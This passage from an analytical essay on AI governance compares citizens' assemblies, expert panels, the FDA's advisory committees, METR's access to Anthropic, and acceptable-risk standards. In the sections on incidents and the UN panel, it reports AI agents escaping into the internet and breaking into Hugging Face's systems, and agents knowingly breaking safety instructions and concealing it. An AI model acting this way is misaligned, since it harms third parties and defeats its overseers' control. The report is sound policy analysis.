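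*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) reports that about half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well as the other model in mathematics, language understanding and helpfulness. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate.

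The experiment supports a more limited conclusion. It compared one public list with one company list, so the difference in bias might come from how the principles were worded rather than who proposed them. It also wasn't a deliberation, since participants heard no witnesses and didn't argue with each other. The filter removed the hardest disagreements. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good above individual rights, others wanted it to put individual liberty first, and neither statement made it into the constitution. Keeping only the principles both groups accept is sensible, but users will still make requests in which liberty and the common good conflict, and the model's response will then depend on the judgement of someone other than the participants.

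In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the company's new constitution, published in January 2026, with advice from the model and a few outside experts. She is also disappointed with OpenAI, whose 2023 programme on democratic input she advised. The programme paid ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop methods of consulting the public, and she thinks it led to nothing close to what the company could have supported.

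### What became of the French climate proposals

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate is the best-known test of what a government does with an assembly's work. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in 2019 after the yellow vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 while respecting social justice. They met for seven sessions over about nine months, and lawyers helped them turn their ideas into draft legislation. They adopted 149 proposals and voted down a 28-hour working week.

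Macron had promised to send the convention's proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly through regulations. He rejected three of them at once, including a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour and a tax on large dividends. Others became law in a weaker form. The convention had wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place, because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording. When the members met again in early 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

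Their anger was understandable, but Macron arguably should not have made the promise. Parliament is accountable to voters and 150 people chosen by lot are not, so legislators should be free to reject an assembly's proposals. Nor could any promise have resolved the disagreement over the speed limit. Members who had spent months looking for ways to cut emissions supported it, while about three-quarters of the French opposed it in a poll that summer. Deliberation had brought public and expert understanding together among the 150 members, but the rest of the country had not taken part. An assembly that recommended a long pause in AI development, or an end to it, could easily find itself similarly at odds with the public.

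### Values and review, but not emergencies

Whether a citizens' assembly is suitable depends on the task. Governing AI involves stating what a society values, diagnosing technical incidents, choosing emergency responses and reviewing whether institutions behaved properly. OpenAI's September 2026 incident, in which a research model got limited access to the internet, involved all four tasks.

Residents chosen by lot could not have diagnosed the fault, and it would have been dangerous to describe the software flaws that were found to a large group before anyone had fixed them. The pause lasted 11 days, so nobody could have convened an assembly in time to decide whether training should stop.

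Before the incident, though, an assembly could have recommended how much risk of an escape is tolerable, which events should always halt training, and whether a company may restart without outside permission. Staff would then have acted quickly within limits that the public had helped to set. Several months after the incident, another assembly could have judged from the record whether the company had kept to those limits and whether its reasons for resuming were good enough. Its members would have needed experts to explain the evidence, much as a jury does, and internal documents that OpenAI would have had to hand over.

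This division of work is less clear for decisions about capability. Members can say they would accept a small risk of disaster in exchange for better medicine, but experts dispute the estimates needed to judge whether a particular model falls within that limit. An assembly could set the limit and have no way to tell whether anyone was applying it honestly.

### Three proposals from 2026

Landemore wants a worldwide deliberation on what AI is for. Because she thinks there may be little time, she proposes three tiers that run at different speeds. In the first, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft constitution within months. In the second, people from around the world would discuss and correct the draft with each other online, with AI systems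 as facilitators. The third would be a series of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, leading to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. She compares the final document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring.

The scale is realistic, since Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But a company's chatbot users don't represent the public, and people who refuse to use chatbots would be left out. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who learned that AI would help run a deliberation were less willing to join it and expected it to be of lower quality. Their reactions depended on their attitudes to AI, so the first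 two tiers might lose many of the sceptics. Landemore admits that the sample could be unrepresentative, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. She also acknowledges that chatbots could distort the answers when summarising them, since an investigation by The Economist found that many models' values are more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it used for comparison. Her later tiers are supposed to catch such errors, but if those tiers never took place, the only draft would belong to the companies.

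*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) addresses the narrower question of why companies and governments keep racing when several of their leaders say they would like to slow down. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory that comes from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and would leave only for fear that the others will. The stag represents a shared slowdown, and the hare represents the lead that one laboratory or country could gain by racing on.

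Some invented numbers show what follows from the comparison. Suppose that two rivals each get 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A rival that thinks the other will slow down with probability q can expect

$$4q \ \text{from slowing down}, \qquad 3q + 2(1-q) = 2 + q \ \text{from racing.}$$

Slowing down is better when q is above two-thirds, so good evidence about the other side can end the race. Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 5 rather than 3. Racing then yields 2 + 3q, which is more than 4q for any q. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a side does better by racing even if it knows for certain that its rival has slowed down.

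Landemore and Tang believe that the situation is really a stag hunt, because a lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a safe, shared slowdown. That is true if the people in charge think the danger is serious. But a government that considers the danger small and expects a lead to bring lasting military superiority is in a prisoner's dilemma, at least in its own view. Better evidence about the risks might change its mind, but more reliable information about its rival's conduct would not.

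Where the stag hunt does apply, the players need a way to verify each other's behaviour and a verifier they all trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access to their systems similar to an employee's. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators engaged by the laboratories and applying the laboratories' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. They want a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both companies and states. Its members would still depend on technical evaluators to find out what was happening inside a data centre, but they could add credibility, because people drawn by lot would be hard to accuse of working for a laboratory or a government. For this to work, China would have to let organisers select Chinese residents by lot and let them speak freely, and Washington would have to believe that it had. Part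 of the necessary organisation may soon exist. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent global assembly that was then being set up to work first on climate.

Kevin Frazier's plan is the most modest of the three and the only one with a built-in incentive for companies to comply. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing. They would choose three model constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 electronic signatures. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to offer a model trained on one of the three, but could train their other models however they liked. Frazier expects many private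 customers to come to prefer the approved standard too.

The long briefing and two-year term would give members far more time to learn than Meta's weekend did. But experts from government and industry would compile the training material, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would probably vet it, assess the candidates and recommend changes. A fairer version would let critics of the industry write part of the briefing. Members would select constitutions without drafting them, so if the main companies submitted similar texts, the council might have little to choose between. The council would have no say in how capable a model became. And because a constitution only describes how a model ought to behave, somebody would have to test whether the model the government bought followed it, a job that Frazier gives to CAISI.

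### Can an assembly constrain anyone?

Critics often say that a few dozen people can't speak for millions. How much this matters depends on how divided the public would be. If 55% of a country would support a rule after careful thought, a random group of 60 would still produce a majority against it about 18% of the time, and a group of 1,001 less than 0.1% of the time. If 80% would support the rule, even the group of 60 would almost never produce a majority against it. A small assembly can therefore detect broad agreement, but its narrow votes deserve little weight. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools could let far more people take part. That would reduce random error, but not the bias that arises when some kinds of people are more likely to volunteer than others.

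Sponsor control is a harder problem. Malkin and Alnemr document that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberative projects, and a sponsor can stop paying whenever it likes. Independent universities and published results make it difficult for a company to hide what participants concluded, but they can't make it act on those conclusions. A Meta employee told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to using public input was "very real". Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) summarises what participants wanted from AI agents but does not list any product that Meta changed as a result.

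In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage. Less than two years earlier, large majorities in all four countries at Meta's own forum had wanted chatbots to avoid romance altogether. In *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025), Alice Siu, the associate director of the Stanford lab, calls the reports a reminder of how often a small group makes such rules behind closed doors, and concludes that companies need more public deliberation. One could also conclude that deliberation without power to bind the company did not prevent the rule.

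Governments have a similar record with ordinary consultations. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited public comments on AI and found that much of what people said never reached policy. To explain this kind of loss, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that institutions record what fits their forms, such as attendance figures and coded comments, and lose the objections that would constrain them most, especially the demand not to use a system at all. They call this the legibility trap. It can happen without bad faith, because an official who has to prove that a consultation took place will naturally count the meetings.

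The evidence comes from 22 documents on three American cases. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, advertised six meetings about a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment, but the people named in its evaluation were staff, service providers, advocates and a judge, with no families among them. In Detroit, the activist Tawana Petty told the city council in 2020 that the police were using racially biased facial recognition on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council renewed the contract, and one member explained that victims of crime wanted every available tool.

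The Detroit councillors may have understood Petty and disagreed with her, and documents alone can't settle whether they did. None of the three cases involved a citizens' assembly, and an assembly with a broad enough remit can recommend against building a technology at all. But the argument fits Meta's forum fairly well. Participants could score 38 proposals from 0 to 10, and the results give a precise average for each but include no score for whether the company should be developing the technology.

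After an assembly's members go home, others have to press for its recommendations. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published an argument that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to random selection and deliberation, and too little to the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, removed three city commissioners over a data centre, but an assembly has no power to remove anyone. It therefore needs parties, unions or campaign groups to take up its recommendations, and these will naturally pick the ones they already liked.

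A legal duty to respond would help. In Oakland, California, the city council may approve new surveillance technology only after considering advice from a citizens' privacy commission and deciding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena regard this as a partial escape from the trap. But the commission has nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested. An assembly reviewing a frontier developer would need its own investigators and a court willing to enforce its requests.

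## What can an expert panel settle?

A residents' assembly that wanted to check on a frontier AI developer would need people who could read its training records. Governments and companies already consult experts in several ways. Some experts review published research and report which conclusions it supports. Others advise an official on a single approval, usually of a medicine. Others go into a company, examine its data or test its models, and report what they find. All of these groups are called expert panels, but they have access to very different evidence, and the findings of some are much easier to ignore than those of others.

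| | Who appoints it | What it sees | How it concludes | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Existing research | Broad agreement among 40 members | Nobody |
| EU scientific panel on AI | The European Commission | Research, plus company information that the Commission agrees to request | A written alert with reasons | Nobody, but the Commission may investigate |
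| US drug advisory committee | The Food and Drug Administration | Trial data and the agency's analysis | A public vote | Nobody, but the agency has to decide |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invited it | Internal data and staff interviews | Its researchers' own judgement | Nobody |

### The UN's forty experts

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. They work from existing research, leave out military uses, and must be useful to policymakers without recommending policies. According to the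 United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026.

Governments still argued about the list of experts. The Inquirer reported that a US representative said the selection was not transparent and that the US would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Ukraine supported the panel but worried that an expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The US concern about authority seems misplaced, since the panel can't set or enforce rules. But the US objection still matters, because most of the leading developers are American and the US government could therefore do the most with the panel's findings.

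The panel first met on March 3 and published its preliminary report on July 1. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), its best-known predecessor, takes six or seven years over each assessment. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, gives one reason in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while nobody at the UN has to approve what the AI panel writes.

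The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have to persuade each other. The panel (2026) called its preliminary report a broad consensus and said no member was expected to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told reporters that it had been deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National. Those findings are therefore hard to dismiss. A group with members from China, Russia and the United States agreed that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of agents violating them is accumulating.

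The same caution can keep a warning out of a consensus report when only a minority accepts it, even if the minority is right. Similarly, the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise left out the full effect of ice sheets flowing faster, because too little published research existed to estimate it, and the next assessment projected a larger rise. A government deciding whether to allow a stronger model should not treat a danger's absence from such a report as evidence that the danger is small.

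The panel described its own difficulty as an evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence before they make big decisions, but by the time it exists it may be too late to act. The panel called the institutions that could independently assess AI's capabilities and risks "embryonic". It can't make these assessments itself, because it reviews existing research and can't require companies to share data. If a company keeps its most important experiments secret, the panel can only report that outsiders don't know the results. The panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to its web page for the *Preliminary Report*. Companies will probably have trained several new models by then.

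Briefs are faster. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The panel published a brief on the breach on September 21 and summarised it in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of an AI system with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it to. Bengio said that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

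The panel was careful to separate what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems would stay controllable. This is about as much as experts can settle after an accident, and it is useful to a government that would otherwise hear mainly from the company involved. The press release was less careful in places. It said that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling", which is a lot to conclude from one incident, even with the wider research the panel reviewed. Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one unedited to coincide with a meeting of world leaders.

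Oweke also questions the panel's independence from the industry, because four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Candidates have to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but disclosure doesn't remove a conflict. Four members can't outvote the other 36, but under a rule of broad agreement a few determined members might be able to keep a finding out. That depends on how much agreement counts as broad, and the General Assembly left the panel's rules of procedure vague because governments could not agree on them. Excluding everyone from the industry would avoid the problem, but the panel would lose some of the people who know most about how companies build the models.

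### An alert that can start an investigation

The European Union has a panel with a more direct connection to a regulator. Under the AI Act, the European Commission appoints up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI developers. They can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. They can also send one if they suspect that a model belongs in the Act's "systemic risk" category, which carries extra duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations.

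The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can also require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers over general-purpose models were due to take effect in August 2026. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company. But the Commission makes the decision at each step, and it doesn't have to act on an alert.

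Even so, the panel has an advantage over most advisers because it can give its opinion without being asked. An official who ignored a reasoned warning would also be under pressure to explain why if the model later caused serious harm, though less so if the alert stayed confidential. The panel's question suits experts fairly well, since deciding whether there is good reason to suspect a risk requires less certainty than estimating its size.

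The Act is weaker on decisions about how capable AI becomes. It mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it only for its own research in California without clearly being subject to the panel's scrutiny.

### When the agency overrules its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it, has used advisory committees for decades. For a difficult application, it may bring together outside doctors and statisticians, usually with a consumer or patient representative. They receive the company's trial results and the agency's analysis, hear from the company and the agency in public, and vote on questions the agency has written. The agency then decides, and is free to ignore the vote.

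Audrey Zhang and colleagues (2019), in the *Milbank Quarterly*, compared the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions between 2008 and 2015 with its advisory committees' votes. The agency departed from the committees' recommendations 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than they had advised. C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Health Forum*, studied votes on drug approvals from 2010 to 2021 and found that approval followed 97% of the favourable votes, but that the agency also approved about a third of the drugs its committees had voted against. The two studies' results may differ partly because a company can return with better evidence after losing a vote, and a study that follows drugs for longer will count more of these later approvals.

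The most notorious departure concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. The complete data later showed that patients on a high dose had declined slightly more slowly in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

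In June 2021 the agency approved the drug anyway, using accelerated approval, which it had not asked the committee to consider. This route allows the FDA to rely on a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab clears amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency accepted this as sufficient. Three committee members resigned. A congressional investigation later criticised the agency's unusually close collaboration with Biogen. Medicare refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

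The committee was right that the evidence for aducanumab was weak. The agency's theory about plaques has since gained some support, because lecanemab, another drug that clears them, modestly slowed patients' decline in a later trial. But the committee was not asked to vote on that theory. Whoever writes an advisory committee's questions can leave one out, as can whoever writes a referendum. The agency can also avoid unwelcome advice by not calling a meeting. Daval and colleagues found that the share of new drugs that went to a committee fell from more than half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

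Still, the public vote made the disagreement impossible to hide. If OpenAI's leadership rejected a safety recommendation from its own staff, people outside the company might not know. A regulator with the power to block releases could use a similar committee to examine frontier models' test results, much as the FDA's advisers examine trials. The committee would have less to examine before a training run, because the model wouldn't exist yet.

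The drug committees also provide some of the best evidence on conflicts of interest. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed the votes of nearly 1,400 members. Members with no financial ties supported approval about 52% of the time, compared with 63% for those whose only ties were to the company applying. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. If AI is similar, a researcher who has consulted for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may be a safer choice for a panel on Anthropic's model than one who has worked only with Anthropic. But rival AI companies share an interest in weak regulation, so having ties to several of them would not prevent bias on every question.

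### How good are experts' forecasts about AI?

Panels are most useful when evidence can settle the question. Many of the hardest questions about frontier AI concern events that have never happened, so experts have to rely on judgement. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for this kind of problem. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and give their reasons. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, and each expert can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful participant to dominate. Experts can also discover from the summary that they disagreed only because they had understood a question differently.

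Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the method with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments added no new safeguards. The figure for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, was 21.5%, falling to 12% if people made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

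An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The researchers had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. An expert who feared a very expensive wave of cybercrime could therefore give the same answer as one who feared a pandemic, and the average doesn't show how many experts had each in mind.

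Even after repeated consultation, the experts in the study remained far apart on the probability of catastrophe, particularly for dangers without a historical record, such as misaligned AI. They readily agreed that ordinary users and the public were highly vulnerable, and that developers and governments bore most of the responsibility for preventing harm. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could in principle resolve disputes about who is vulnerable, but that disputes about responsibility are largely about values.

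The estimates may also be too high. Only 20% of the people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey, other respondents volunteered, and people who specialise in a danger may do so because it worries them. Expert reports are also not always independent of each other. Aleksandra Korolova is on the UN panel and co-wrote the Delphi study, and both groups draw on the same published papers, so one mistake could appear in several reports.

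The choice of experts can largely determine a panel's answer before anyone deliberates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI specialists, mostly academics who had published at a leading conference. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

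| | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own usually also thought that the risks were overstated and that we could turn it off. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and were much more worried. The least worried were also the least familiar with concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as avoiding being shut down. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only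 the name. The most worried, however, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

Field concludes that better communication of AI safety should start with its basic concepts. That might reduce the disagreement, but a correlation can't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to study them. The sample was also small, with only about ten safety researchers, and just 10% of the people he contacted replied. Still, differences this large mean that anyone appointing a panel on AI risk should have to explain their choice of specialists.

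An expert's track record in forecasting would be a better guide than their job title. The Forecasting Research Institute began to build such a record in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting political and economic events, made forecasts alone and then argued in teams, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive explanations. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. After months of argument, the two groups' forecasts were hardly any closer.

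Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers, and both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's 2025 follow-up looked at three standard tests of language models and at whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes on these four measures a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the Olympiad result at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%, and systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved it in July 2025.

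The experts predicted AI progress better than the other group, but still badly. Across all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy on the short-term questions was not associated with any particular view of the risk of extinction, so the results don't show whose estimate for 2100 to believe.

Forecasts can also change faster than institutions can use them. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. All the group's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development. Previously, even the earliest forecast gave such AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Less than a year before the update, the group had moved its dates later.

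Changing a forecast after new evidence is good practice, and the update rested mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. But a government that had scheduled its safety law for 2029 based on the old forecast would now risk acting too late. It would be safer to tie the law to something experts can measure, such as a model's test score or the speed of a company's research, and ask them to keep measuring it.

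### What METR saw at Anthropic

Measuring the speed of a company's research requires access to the company. Anthropic invited METR to do this in 2026, and the arrangement shows that outside evaluators can learn a lot but may be able to share little of it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is a nonprofit that accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to models. Its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October.

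Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of what METR published in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, staff surveys, and internal documents on research AI had done by itself. They interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

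METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in the research. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. At 1.3 times the old speed, a year's worth of progress takes about nine months, and at 3 times it takes four. The researchers found no bottleneck that seemed likely to stop progress in the following 12 months, but they were not confident, and had changed their minds several times as they got more information.

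According to Mowshowitz, the result surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. This is a strong argument for access, because METR's researchers were already among the best-informed outsiders and still learned something important once they had it.

The public can check only part of the reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers who can't see it have to trust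 METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. He has a point, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's profits, and an outsider can't tell which reason applied to a given paragraph.

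Redaction is a smaller problem for some subjects. Earlier in 2026, METR examined the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaping their developers' control. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Once a company has fixed a weakness in its monitoring, it can often describe the weakness without helping competitors, but evidence about what makes research faster is valuable to competitors until they have it. Outside evaluators may therefore find it hardest to publish their evidence on the questions that matter most for capability decisions.

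METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In a May 2026 review, it concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models in July had been low. But it thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then, and that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated how fast research was accelerating. Anthropic kept cooperating after the criticism in May, which is encouraging, but another company might stop inviting reviewers who criticize it.

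No rule obliged Anthropic to respond to the November findings. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, the company announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have contributed to the announcement, but McCandlish had already promised an update on where the company stood.

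A law could fix some of these weaknesses fairly simply. It could give evaluators a right of access, so they wouldn't need an invitation, and require them to send their full report to a regulator bound by confidentiality. Anthropic could still keep its methods from competitors, but it would no longer choose who read the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress could act more quickly by subpoenaing the 100 pages METR has already written.

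## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Even a regulator that could read everything METR saw at Anthropic would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Acceptable risk is the level that someone with authority decides to allow for the sake of the benefits. Aviation and nuclear regulators have quantified it for decades. Frontier AI companies mostly haven't, and their safety policies barely mention consulting anyone else about it.

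### Aviation and nuclear power

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects manufacturers to show that any failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely has a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The figure started from the accident record. Aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight-hours from operational and airframe causes, and failures on board accounted for about 10% of these, according to the aviation training company Sassofia (2024). That gives one accident per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last step, which assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident:

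$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 \div 100 = 10^{-9}$$

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate the chance of several failing together. If three independent systems each fail once in a thousand hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion.

A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year could meet the standard and still have about five fatal accidents a year from such failures. Somebody had to judge that air travel was worth those accidents, because there was no way to calculate whether the old accident rate was a reasonable place to start.

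British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Between these levels, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

These figures came out of a long public inquiry in the 1980s into plans for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Suffolk. The inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated nuclear safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The executive published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after receiving comments. The document compared the 1 in 10,000 limit for members of the public with the average person's risk of dying in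 a road accident.

Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, had recommended a similar upper limit for nuclear power, based on the risks that people routinely accept in daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West cite his work in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) to argue that American safety limits came largely from democratic deliberation, and that AI companies are now setting their own. This overstates the public's role in the aviation figure, which specialists derived and the public never voted on. But Congress gave the FAA its authority, and Boeing can't change the standard on its own. The FAA standardised its criteria for assessing aircraft systems through a formal regulation, *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

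### Why an ability is only a stand-in for a risk

Frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's are called "High" and "Critical". A company might strengthen its safeguards once a model can give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon. But a capability threshold doesn't measure how likely an attack is or set how many deaths would be too many.

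The same model, with the same score on a test of its abilities, can pose very different risks depending on how it is released. Suppose a model adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance that an attempt to make a weapon succeeds. If the company screens its users and only ten people a year make a serious attempt with the model's help, it adds about a 0.1% annual chance that someone succeeds. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download and 500 people a year try, it adds about 5%.

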